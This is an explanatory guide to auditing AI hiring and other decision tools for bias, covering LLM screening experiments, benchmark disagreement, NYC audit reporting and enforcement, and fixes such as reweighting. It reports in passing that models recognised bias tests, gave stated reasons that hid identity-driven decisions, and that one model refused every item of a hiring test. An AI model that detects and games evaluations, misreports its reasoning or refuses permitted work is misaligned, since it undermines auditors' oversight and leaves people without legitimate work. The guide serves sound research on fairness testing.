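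Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models the same application under four names, and the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to all applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie may just reflect otherwise identical content. To get informative rankings, the researchers varied the candidates' quality and spread the names evenly across the quality levels. The models then said, without being asked, that they were in a bias test only 2% of the time.

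Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White ones, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. This is good evidence that the names made little difference to shortlisting by the five models tested. But the researchers used minimal prompts, and an employer's prompt usually contains much more.

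### Realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how adding realistic detail to a prompt affects bias in hiring recommendations. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real IT CVs and included an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. They then named the company as Meta and added job locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

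When gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. Reading a model's stated reasons is therefore a poor way to check for bias.

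Stricter selection, rather than the company text itself, may explain part of the change. With the bare prompt, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap between groups. In the realistic setting, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten should therefore run its paired test with an acceptance rate of about 10%.

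These models are now old, and the experiment covered only one occupation and left out detailed job descriptions. Its 11-point gap doesn't predict what another employer will find, but it is a good reason to distrust a test of the model on its own.

### Whether the screener can judge applicants at all

A tool that gives everyone the same score will pass any test for gaps between groups. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, checked for this in the free versions of eight chat products, 13 variants in all. He submitted three fictitious CVs under 18 names, then tested whether each product could match a CV to the right job.

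The faster version of Grok gave the finance and human resources (HR) CVs the same average score whatever name was on them. For the HR job, it gave an HR manager and a call-centre manager 92 out of 100 each, and a finance specialist 89. ChatGPT's faster version gave the same three candidates 83, 61 and 24. Webster then submitted a service worker's CV for a finance director's job. Grok gave it 15, but gave 92 to a similar CV stuffed with finance terms used nonsensically.

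Webster's bias results are harder to interpret, because he mainly compared each named CV with one whose name he had removed. Gemini's faster version scored the weakest CV between 8 and 24 points lower when it had a name, including 21 points lower for White men. This shows that adding a name changed the score, but an assessor looking for bias needs to compare the groups with each other. Webster also used only three names for each combination of race and sex, with three runs each.

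The competence check takes little enough work to add to every paired test. The assessor can submit CVs for the wrong job, remove required qualifications and add irrelevant keywords. If the scores barely change when required qualifications are missing, a small gap between groups is weak evidence that the system is fair.

None of these experiments tested a commercial hiring product as an employer runs it. Webster came closest by using live products, but he warns that free chat services aren't equivalent to vendors' hiring systems. Roy and colleagues tested parts of a screening system they had designed, leaving out steps such as recruiters' decisions, and Yashwant and colleagues used an example pipeline. An employer can test the product as it runs it by sending paired CVs through its own account, provided it keeps them separate from real applications.

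### Ten bias tests on ten models

Buyers often see a benchmark score before they can test anything themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that anyone can put to any model, so its scores look comparable. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they are. The researchers rebuilt ten tests for gender bias about occupations, with 268 items in total. They ran each item three times on each of ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large.

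In the table, size is the average distance of the models' scores from zero. Direction is positive when answers favoured men or followed stereotypes, and negative when they favoured women. Reliability measures how similarly two halves of a test rank the models, with 1 as the ideal.

| Test | What the model does | Size | Direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes imaginary people | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
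| Hiring | Chooses between equal candidates, with no ties | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes references | 0.14 | −0.04 | None |
| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | None |
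| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions with swapped names | 0.04 | 0.00 | None |
| BBQ | Answers questions that lack key facts | Near zero | Not scored | None |
| BiasAsker | Compares groups directly | Near zero | Not scored | Depends on one model |

Guey and colleagues count the first eight tests as detecting bias because the intervals for their sizes exclude zero. This criterion is easy to meet, since an average of sizes is above zero even when the scores scatter randomly around zero. The evidence is much stronger for the first five tests, whose direction stayed the same in at least 95% of resamples. For Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval, the resamples split close to evenly between the two directions.

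The well-known tests BBQ and BiasAsker no longer distinguish between these models, because nearly all of them now answer "unknown" or "equal". A perfect score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

The direction of the bias depended on the kind of answer. Models favoured women when they had to choose a candidate or take a position on mirrored statements, but followed stereotypes when they described imaginary people or interpreted pronouns. A follow-up on social class found the same split. Models forced to choose picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of people were still mildly stereotyped. An employer that uses one model to screen CVs and write job adverts may need to check the two tasks for opposite biases.

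### Why the tests disagree about which model is worst

To see whether the tests agreed on an order, Guey and colleagues ranked the models by size of bias on each of the first eight. They left out Claude Sonnet 4, which refused every item of the hiring test. Kendall's W measures agreement between m rankings of n models:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across the tests, and R̄ is the average of those sums. If every test ranks the models in the same order, W is 1. Eight random rankings give a W of about 0.12 on average. The observed W was 0.07, with a p-value of 0.83, meaning that about 83% of sets of random rankings agreed at least as well. For example, a buyer comparing the nine models would find that Mistral Large had the largest bias on WinoBias and the smallest on the hiring test.

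Noise could explain the disagreement, since ten similar models are hard to rank. The researchers added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, to widen the differences between models. The reliability of Marked Personas rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but agreement between the tests stayed at chance level. Among the six weaker models alone, W was 0.11 (p = 0.68). Only two of the six tests used in this comparison rated the weaker models as more biased overall.

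Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. The consistent split in direction supports this conclusion, but the control doesn't settle it. BiasLab's reliability rose only to 0.22 and OpinionQA's to 0.13, so noise could still hide some agreement. The control also left out the two most reliable tests, Hiring and WinoBias. With nine models and eight tests, the main comparison could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

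The tests were also short, with between 12 and 40 items each. A standard formula estimates how many times longer a test of reliability r must be to reach a target reliability t:

k = t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need to grow from 12 items to about 38, Marked Personas from 40 to about 248, and BiasLab from 32 to about 1,000. These figures are rough because the reliability estimates are very uncertain. Longer tests would make each benchmark's ranking more stable, but they wouldn't make benchmarks that measure different things agree.

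The study is also limited because the researchers rebuilt the tests instead of running the original code, worked only in English and wrote two of the tests themselves. For social class, the tests' rankings of the models again showed no agreement. For age, the rankings agreed more than expected by chance (p = 0.012), but the result was no longer significant without the two tests on which the models barely differed.

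A clear benchmark result is evidence that a model shows a particular bias on a particular kind of task, but a better score doesn't establish that model A is less biased than model B, or that a screening tool built on model A will treat applicants alike. Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, so if two vendors quote different ones, the buyer will learn more by asking both to run the same paired test with the buyer's prompt and job descriptions.

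### Auditing single decisions

An applicant who challenges a rejection wants an explanation of her own case, which benchmarks and average gaps can't provide. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes a paired test for every decision. The method replaces the applicant's protected characteristics, and any close stand-ins for them, with those of the advantaged group, scores the applicant again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes.

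Barach tried this on conventional scoring models he had trained himself, not on a language model or a vendor's product. One model used US census records and treated high income as the equivalent of being selected. In one case, the swap raised the score from 28.1 to 66.3, which turned a rejection into an acceptance. The method's breakdown by sex, age and race accounts for only about 22 of those 38 points, because it relies on a simpler approximation of the model.

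The paper defines a wrongful rejection as one that the swap would reverse. It reports that reviewers can find half of the wrongly rejected people by checking the 1% of decisions with the largest score changes, but must check 32% of decisions if they select by group membership. This comparison is of limited use because the method already computes the swap for everyone, so an employer could list all the affected people, whose cases made up 0.9% of decisions. Reversing all the flagged decisions also left large gaps between groups, because education and working hours were related to sex and race.

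The idea is harder to apply to a language model. A CV has no single field for race, and Chen and Xiao's results suggest that clues can remain in the applicant's own sentences. Scores can also change sharply for no consistent reason. Roy and colleagues found that surnames linked to protected castes in India had no overall effect, yet one model scored the same CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Another model, scoring a different CV, produced an equally large gap in favour of the surname linked to a protected group.

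A single changed score is reason for a person to review the case, but it doesn't establish that the system disadvantages a group. The assessor should rerun both versions of the application and try several names from each group. If swapping names within a group changes the score as much as swapping between groups, the scoring is unreliable, which is still unfair to the applicant.

### Letting the public help find problems

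All these methods test only for problems that somebody has thought of. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched more widely by working through a US government list of daily activities. GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two options for each activity, then chose between the options while playing 20 people from each group. Its choices differed by the character's race, gender identity or political ideology in 506 scenarios. In one, it had every non-binary character make their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

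The search discarded scenarios without a gap and often tried again, so the 506 cases don't show how common such bias is. Most of the cases probably didn't arise by chance, because two other models reproduced the order of the groups in over 90% of the 306 cases the researchers reran. But playing a person is different from judging an applicant, so an employer can't assume the same patterns will appear in its own screening.

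The researchers then asked 500 people which of two cases more urgently needed review. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. The combined answers still showed some clear priorities, especially decisions with high stakes and cases where every character in a group chose the same way. But some participants dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed. One accepted a difference in how male and female characters cared for children, saying men are "normally more handsoff".

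An employer can get test ideas from the public without letting a vote decide what counts as bias. It could ask applicants, recruiters and disability groups which details of a CV might count against someone, then turn each suggestion into a paired test. One person's suggestion can be worth testing even if most others think it normal for that detail to count against an applicant.

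## Reporting the results

A useful report gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the main calculation and judge how far to trust it. If the employer with the CV-scoring tool announces only that an audit found an impact ratio of 0.92 for women and "no evidence of bias", readers can't tell whether the figure comes from the employer's own applicants, which version of the tool scored them, or whether recruiters use the cut-off that the auditor tested.

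### What a report must contain

The example below covers one job. It reuses the earlier case in which the tool selected 200 of 400 men and 38 of 100 women, and adds 60 applicants who did not state their sex.

| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| System | CV scorer, version 4.2. First used 3 March 2025; this version since 12 January 2026 |
| Decision and cut-off | Interview invitations for sales assistants, at 75 points or more |
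| Data | Historical data: all 560 of this employer's applicants from 1 February to 31 July 2026 |
| Measure and test | Impact ratio against the group with the highest rate, with a threshold of 0.8; z-test at the 5% level. Fixed on 15 January 2026 |
| Missing data | 60 applicants did not state their sex. Their answers could put the ratio anywhere from 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Assessor | Names, employer, who paid, and what data and systems they could see |
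| Finding | Adverse impact against women among applicants who stated their sex (z = 2.15). Cause unknown |
| Action | Head of recruitment to report on the cause by 30 September 2026 |

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 (comparison group) |
| Women | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 (0.58 to 0.99) |
| Not stated | 60 | 21 | 35% | Not calculated |

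The dates show that all the data come from the current version and that the assessor chose the measure before seeing any results. The last row of the second table shows that applicants who skipped the question did worse than those who answered, so a reader shouldn't assume that the two groups are alike. The lower limit of 0.52 applies if the 39 rejected applicants in that row were all women and the 21 selected ones were all men, and the upper limit applies if the reverse is true.

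Counts let readers catch mistakes, such as a mistake in the City of New York's own example of a CV-screening audit. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants and 204 selections, for a ratio of 0.97, but its table by race and sex lists 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections. Missing data on sex could explain the 13 extra applicants in the first table but not the 32 extra selections. The second table's counts give a ratio of 0.84.

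The report should also state which outcome is favorable. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of a plagiarism detector, where being "selected" is bad for the applicant, so a high impact ratio means the opposite of what a reader would expect.

An employer that runs tests for several jobs needs a results table for each job and a list of every comparison it planned and ran. If the system is built on a language model, the report should also include the prompt, the settings and the exact model version.

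New York City requires much less. The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants with unknown race or sex, and each group's count, rate and ratio. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool. An auditor who uses test data must explain why, and how they obtained it. The rule doesn't require the tool's version, the job, the employer's real cut-off, any measure of uncertainty or what the employer will do about the results.

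### What New York employers published

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for each combination of tool and position as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

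| What a reader looks for | What the 116 audits contained |
|---|---|
| Date of first use | Missing from 86% |
| Job or position | Missing from 62% |
| Auditor's name | Missing from 3.4% |
| Applicants' race and sex | Incomplete in 83% |
| Comparison with the highest-rated group | 54% had at least one ratio above 1 |
| Ratios of 0.8 or more | 53% had at least one below 0.8 |

The rule requires the date of first use, so a missing date is the clearest sign that employers weren't following the rule. Most of the audits with a ratio above 1 were done by DCI Consulting Group on tools sold by HireVue. DCI's way of combining data sometimes made a lower-scoring group the comparison group. Another audit ignored groups below 2% of the data when picking the comparison group but still published their ratios. The 54% therefore reflects a few firms' methods, repeated across many audits, more than a widespread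 error.

The 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) covers a smaller set of reports, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are the comparison groups' own. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. In the larger study, none of the low ratios came from overall comparisons of men and women. They all involved race, or race combined with sex, where groups are smaller and chance has more influence.

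Missing data could hide more low ratios. Several reports lacked race or sex data for well over half of their applicants. Under the bounds described in the section on group membership, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 with the extreme assumption and 28% with the milder one. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools had a gap.

About 16% of the reports used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell what kind of data another 9% used. Some of the test data had little to do with applicants. The randomly generated scores mentioned earlier will give every group similar results whatever the tool does, and another audit's test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. A reader can spot such problems only if the report describes how the auditor made the data.

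When audits used historical data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained identical results, apparently from the same underlying analyses. City rules allow employers to share an audit, so this may be legal, but someone applying to Pfizer could easily take the figures for Pfizer's own. Employers could prevent that confusion by adding one sentence that says how many employers contributed data and what share of the applicants were their own.

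The researchers often couldn't compare one year's results with the next. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those seemed to reuse data from the same period as the first. Employers and auditors also posted new reports at the old web address, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, and they had to drop it from the study. New York requires employers to keep the summary online for six months after they last use the tool, but the rule doesn't require them to keep last year's. An employer can avoid the problem by giving each report its own dated address.

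Some organisations drew conclusions that their audits couldn't support. One dashboard marked every result green, meaning "clear", from test data alone. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one. A defensible conclusion would be narrower, such as this one for the specimen: "Among applicants who stated their sex, women were selected at 76% of the men's rate. We did not test for age or disability."

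Gerchick and colleagues would still like auditors to reach an overall verdict, as financial auditors do, provided they publish their criteria. They also recommend a public register that holds every audit in a machine-readable format, and a section in each report naming who reviewed the results and how the organisation decides what to change. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

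### Employers that publish nothing

The 44 reports come from the employers and vendors that chose to publish, and there were few of them from the start. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* described an early search by the Cybersecurity Law Report that found results from five companies.

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students go through the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

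Those figures don't show how many of the others broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and some may have sent their notices by email. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover them, because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. An employer doesn't need an audit if it says its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview, even if another employer using the same product does need one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether one was required.

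An employer may also have done an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. At $1,500 a day, the fine for using a tool unlawfully all year comes to at most $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost far more. No federal body had promised to protect employers that published audits under a local law. An employer with a poor ratio could therefore save money by not publishing it, and the employers with the worst ratios had the strongest reason not to publish. The published ratios are probably better, on average, than those of all the tools in use, though nobody knows by how much.

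### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest summary of the findings. They wrote it for DCI Consulting, which produced many of the audits above and stands to gain business from stricter enforcement.

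DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. None has been proved, and one company could account for several, but the difference suggests that DCWP's reviewers either weren't checking everything the law requires or lacked the expertise to judge it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

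The 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. So the review could find faults in what employers had posted, but not employers that should have posted an audit and hadn't.

Complaints were supposed to reveal those employers, but the department received only two in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to test it, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

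DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, work more closely with the technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The promised improvements would therefore mostly affect employers that already publish something.

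The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a speech in which Levine stressed enforcing existing laws on AI.

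More staff would remove the department's main excuse for waiting for complaints. But its agenda also includes hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions, so hiring audits may not come first. Employers can better judge how serious the city is once it starts asking companies that have published nothing how they use their tools.

### What different readers need

Managers have to decide whether to keep using the tool, so they need to see the main finding on the first page and to know how many people are affected, what the choices are and who is responsible for the next step. For the specimen, that means telling them that another 12 women would have got interviews if the tool had selected women at the men's rate, because a page of impact ratios alone is easy to approve and forget.

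A regulator needs to be able to repeat the work, which requires the written plan, counts for every job and group, records of changes to the model and cut-off, and earlier reports. It should also see the underlying records, with names removed, because it can't tell from published totals whether someone left out a bad month.

The public version can be shorter, but it should keep the counts, the missing data and the limits of the test. Results for small groups can expose individuals. If an employer's only Native American applicant was rejected, a row showing 0 of 1 reveals her result to anyone who knows she applied. The employer may be able to avoid this by merging groups or reporting over a longer period, but New York requires the count for each category, even those the auditor leaves out of the impact ratios.

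Applicants want to know what the tool will do with their own application, and they can't learn that from an average over thousands of other people. Before they apply, they need to know that a tool will score them, what it looks at, how to ask for an adjustment or another form of assessment, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. New York's notice covers part of this, but the employer doesn't have to offer an alternative process. Wright and colleagues found that the law did little for ordinary job seekers because the information was hard to find and use. They also point out that applicants get no comparable figures on human recruiters, so applicants can't tell whether avoiding the tool improves their chances.

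The versions can differ in detail but should all contain the same main result. If managers read that the tool has adverse impact against women while the website says the audit found "no evidence of bias", that contradiction is a much bigger problem for the employer than the adverse impact ratio.

### Publishing or keeping the work privileged

An employer may prefer to conduct its assessment through a lawyer because, in the United States, attorney-client privilege generally lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from a court if their purpose is legal advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their existing bias audits, so that they can fix any gaps before a regulator finds them.

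The argument for keeping a test private is that people look harder for problems when the results can't immediately be used against them. An analyst can write "this cut-off is probably indefensible" without worrying that the sentence will turn up in a lawsuit. The employer can also test several alternatives and discuss their legal risks frankly. If the employer would otherwise not test at all, applicants are better off with a private test, provided the employer acts on the results.

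Outsiders can't check what an employer does with analyses it keeps confidential. An employer could run ten analyses in private and publish the one with the best ratio, and readers would see only a respectable audit. Confidentiality can also hinder repairs, because lawyers usually limit who may read privileged work, and the engineers and recruiters who need the findings may not be allowed to see them.

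Legal privilege covers communications, so the other side can still demand the underlying records of who applied and who got an interview, and its own expert can calculate the ratio. Courts may refuse to protect work that the company would have done anyway for business reasons, even if a lawyer was copied into the emails. A company normally can't use the favourable parts of a privileged study in its defence while withholding the rest. In New York City, the employer must publish a summary of the audit regardless of who commissioned it.

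Some laws now give employers a reason to disclose their test results. Connecticut's new AI law, SB5, doesn't require bias audits, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the law allows courts and the state's human rights commission to consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. An employer that wants credit for its testing will have to disclose that evidence. Disclosure is still risky, because the same evidence could show that the employer knew about a gap and didn't fix it.

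For a routine assessment, the employer should probably keep the plan, the counts, the results and a record of any changes as ordinary business documents, and seek privileged advice on their legal implications. It should decide on this split before the first calculation. If lawyers take over only when a ratio falls below 0.8, the ordinary file will contain just the favorable results, and the next person to assess the tool will be misled.

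## Finding the cause of a gap and choosing a fix

The specimen report found adverse impact against women but listed the cause as unknown. Choosing a fix without knowing the cause is guesswork. The model could be marking down career breaks, or recruiters could be passing over high-scoring women, and retraining the model or training the recruiters would address only one of these problems.

### Telling the causes apart

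| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it | Fix to consider first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the data | Compare a sample of each group's records with the original documents, correct them and score them again | One group has more errors, and the gap shrinks after correction | Repair the records or the software that reads them |
| Unrepresentative training data | Compare how well the model predicts its own target in each group, then retrain with more cases from the smaller group | Predictions are worse for one group and improve with more of its cases | Collect or reweight training data |
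| A target that measures the wrong thing | Compare people with equal scores on a better measure of what the organisation wants to know | The model predicts its target equally well for both groups, but equal scores mean different things | Change the target |
| A feature that stands in for group membership | Give everyone the same value for that feature and score them again | The gap shrinks, and the feature predicts little within each group | Remove, cap or replace the feature |
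| A badly placed cut-off | Recalculate the ratio at several cut-offs | The gap is large at the current cut-off and small at other workable ones | Move the cut-off for everyone |
| Human use of the output | Compare final decisions on people with similar scores | One group does worse at the same score | Change what reviewers see or when they may overrule the tool |

The checks on records, cut-offs and human decisions should come first because they mostly need the employer's own data. In the specimen, everyone with at least 75 points got an interview, so the recruiters didn't cause the gap. Suppose the ratio stays between 0.74 and 0.79 at every cut-off from 60 to 85. Suppose also that the employer compares 50 men's and 50 women's CVs with the data the tool extracted, and finds two errors in each group. The cause is then probably in the model.

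Next, the employer asks the vendor to rescore all the applicants as if nobody had taken a career break. (If the system is a language model, the employer can do this itself by editing copies of the CVs.) This time 47 women pass instead of 38, and 201 men instead of 200. The ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.94, so career breaks account for most of the gap.

The feature could still be legitimate if people who have taken breaks do the job less well. To check, the employer can compare the performance of staff with and without breaks, separately for men and women, although its staff may not resemble its applicants. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a review of a lender's model by the law firm Relman Colfax, describes a "close proxy" as a variable that is predictive solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. Breaks fit that description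 if they don't predict performance among either men or women.

One cause of a gap can result from another. For example, the model may mark down breaks because the vendor trained it to predict whom past recruiters chose. Removing the feature would not change that target, and the model could pick up other signs of the same preference. A gap can also remain after all six checks because the groups differ in something the job requires. The employer then has to rely on the business-purpose defence, and should still look for an alternative with a smaller gap.

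### When the system predicts the wrong thing

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from US health care, where hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted future costs, not illness. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients, and they got lower scores. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

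Testing the algorithm only against the costs it was built to predict would not have revealed this gap, because it predicted costs equally well for both groups. To find it, the researchers had to compare the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of health.

The manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the new target combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions and reduced bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%. Neither figure measures how many more Black patients hospitals later enrolled.

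Changing the target is often the most thorough fix, but it requires data on a better outcome, which may have its own bias. For example, patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded conditions as well as lower costs. An organisation can compare several candidate targets before it rebuilds anything. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity and uses it to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. AEquity needed data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased of the three.

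The employer has a similar choice of what to predict. Recruiters' hiring decisions are easy to predict from old records, but a model that predicts them reproduces the recruiters' preferences. Performance ratings are closer to what the employer wants to know, though they depend on managers' judgement.

### Changing the features or the training

A model can also use features that have little to do with its purpose. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, although none of them is relevant to stroke. They identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who don't.

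Removing such a feature is simple, but others may carry the same information. A model without postcodes can still infer similar information from the length of an applicant's commute. Relman Colfax also warns that a complex model can combine harmless-looking inputs to predict group membership, which testing one variable at a time won't detect.

Capping a feature keeps some of its predictive value. A lender might treat any credit account older than 120 months as 120 months old, so that the model can't use longer histories to pick out older borrowers. The employer could cap years of experience in the same way. However, the model can then no longer use real differences above the cap.

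Upstart, the lender in the Relman Colfax review, replaced a feature in its model that grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores with one based on graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, so that the average for these colleges equals the average for all others. A college 10% above the average for its category now counts as 10% above average overall.

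If the problem lies in the training data, the developer can collect more cases or change how much each one counts. Suppose past investigators labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as suspicious. To remove the link between label and background, the developer gives each of the 40 a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each of the 60 a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. Among applicants not labelled suspicious, Western applicants get 0.83 and non-Western applicants get 1.25. People labelled suspicious then make up half of each group's total weight. This works only if the difference came from biased labelling, because if the difference was real, the model will learn something false from the weighted data.

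With a fairness constraint, the developer trains the model to minimise errors subject to a limit such as |r₁ − r₂| ≤ 0.05, where r₁ and r₂ are the groups' selection rates. In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's scores, and penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. Both methods can reduce accuracy, and both optimise only the measure the developer chose, on the data the developer had. Pymetrics also built its models to avoid adverse impact, but some positions where the models were in use still showed it.

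### Amsterdam's corrected model

Amsterdam tested a correction more openly than most organisations do. The city wanted a model to select welfare applications for investigation, with fewer investigations overall and less bias than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city gave journalists its code and documents and ran their tests on its own data.

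The model used 15 features, none of which was the applicant's sex or ethnicity. The city first tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
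| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data by nationality, as described above. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, but the gap in false positive rates for full-time parents grew.

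The city then ran a live pilot from June to August 2023, and the Dutch government's algorithm register listed the city's bias analysis among the pilot's advantages. In the pilot, the corrected model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original problem. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations, but these were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to find a problem. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

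The two faults probably had different causes. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants, so the model flagged too many people. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. The applicants may have changed, and the pilot was so short that chance may have affected the result. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, and reweighting can't correct labels that are wrong in different ways for different groups.

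Amsterdam compared groups carefully on past data but didn't foresee what happened in use, so a fix that works on old cases needs a live trial before the organisation relies on it. The city's result doesn't mean that reweighting always fails.

### Moving the cut-off, changing the human step or withdrawing the system

Moving the cut-off is quick and needs no access to the model. In the earlier example, lowering it from 75 points back to 60 would raise the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.96. But 98 of the 200 applicants would pass instead of 34, so recruiters would have to hold almost three times as many interviews.

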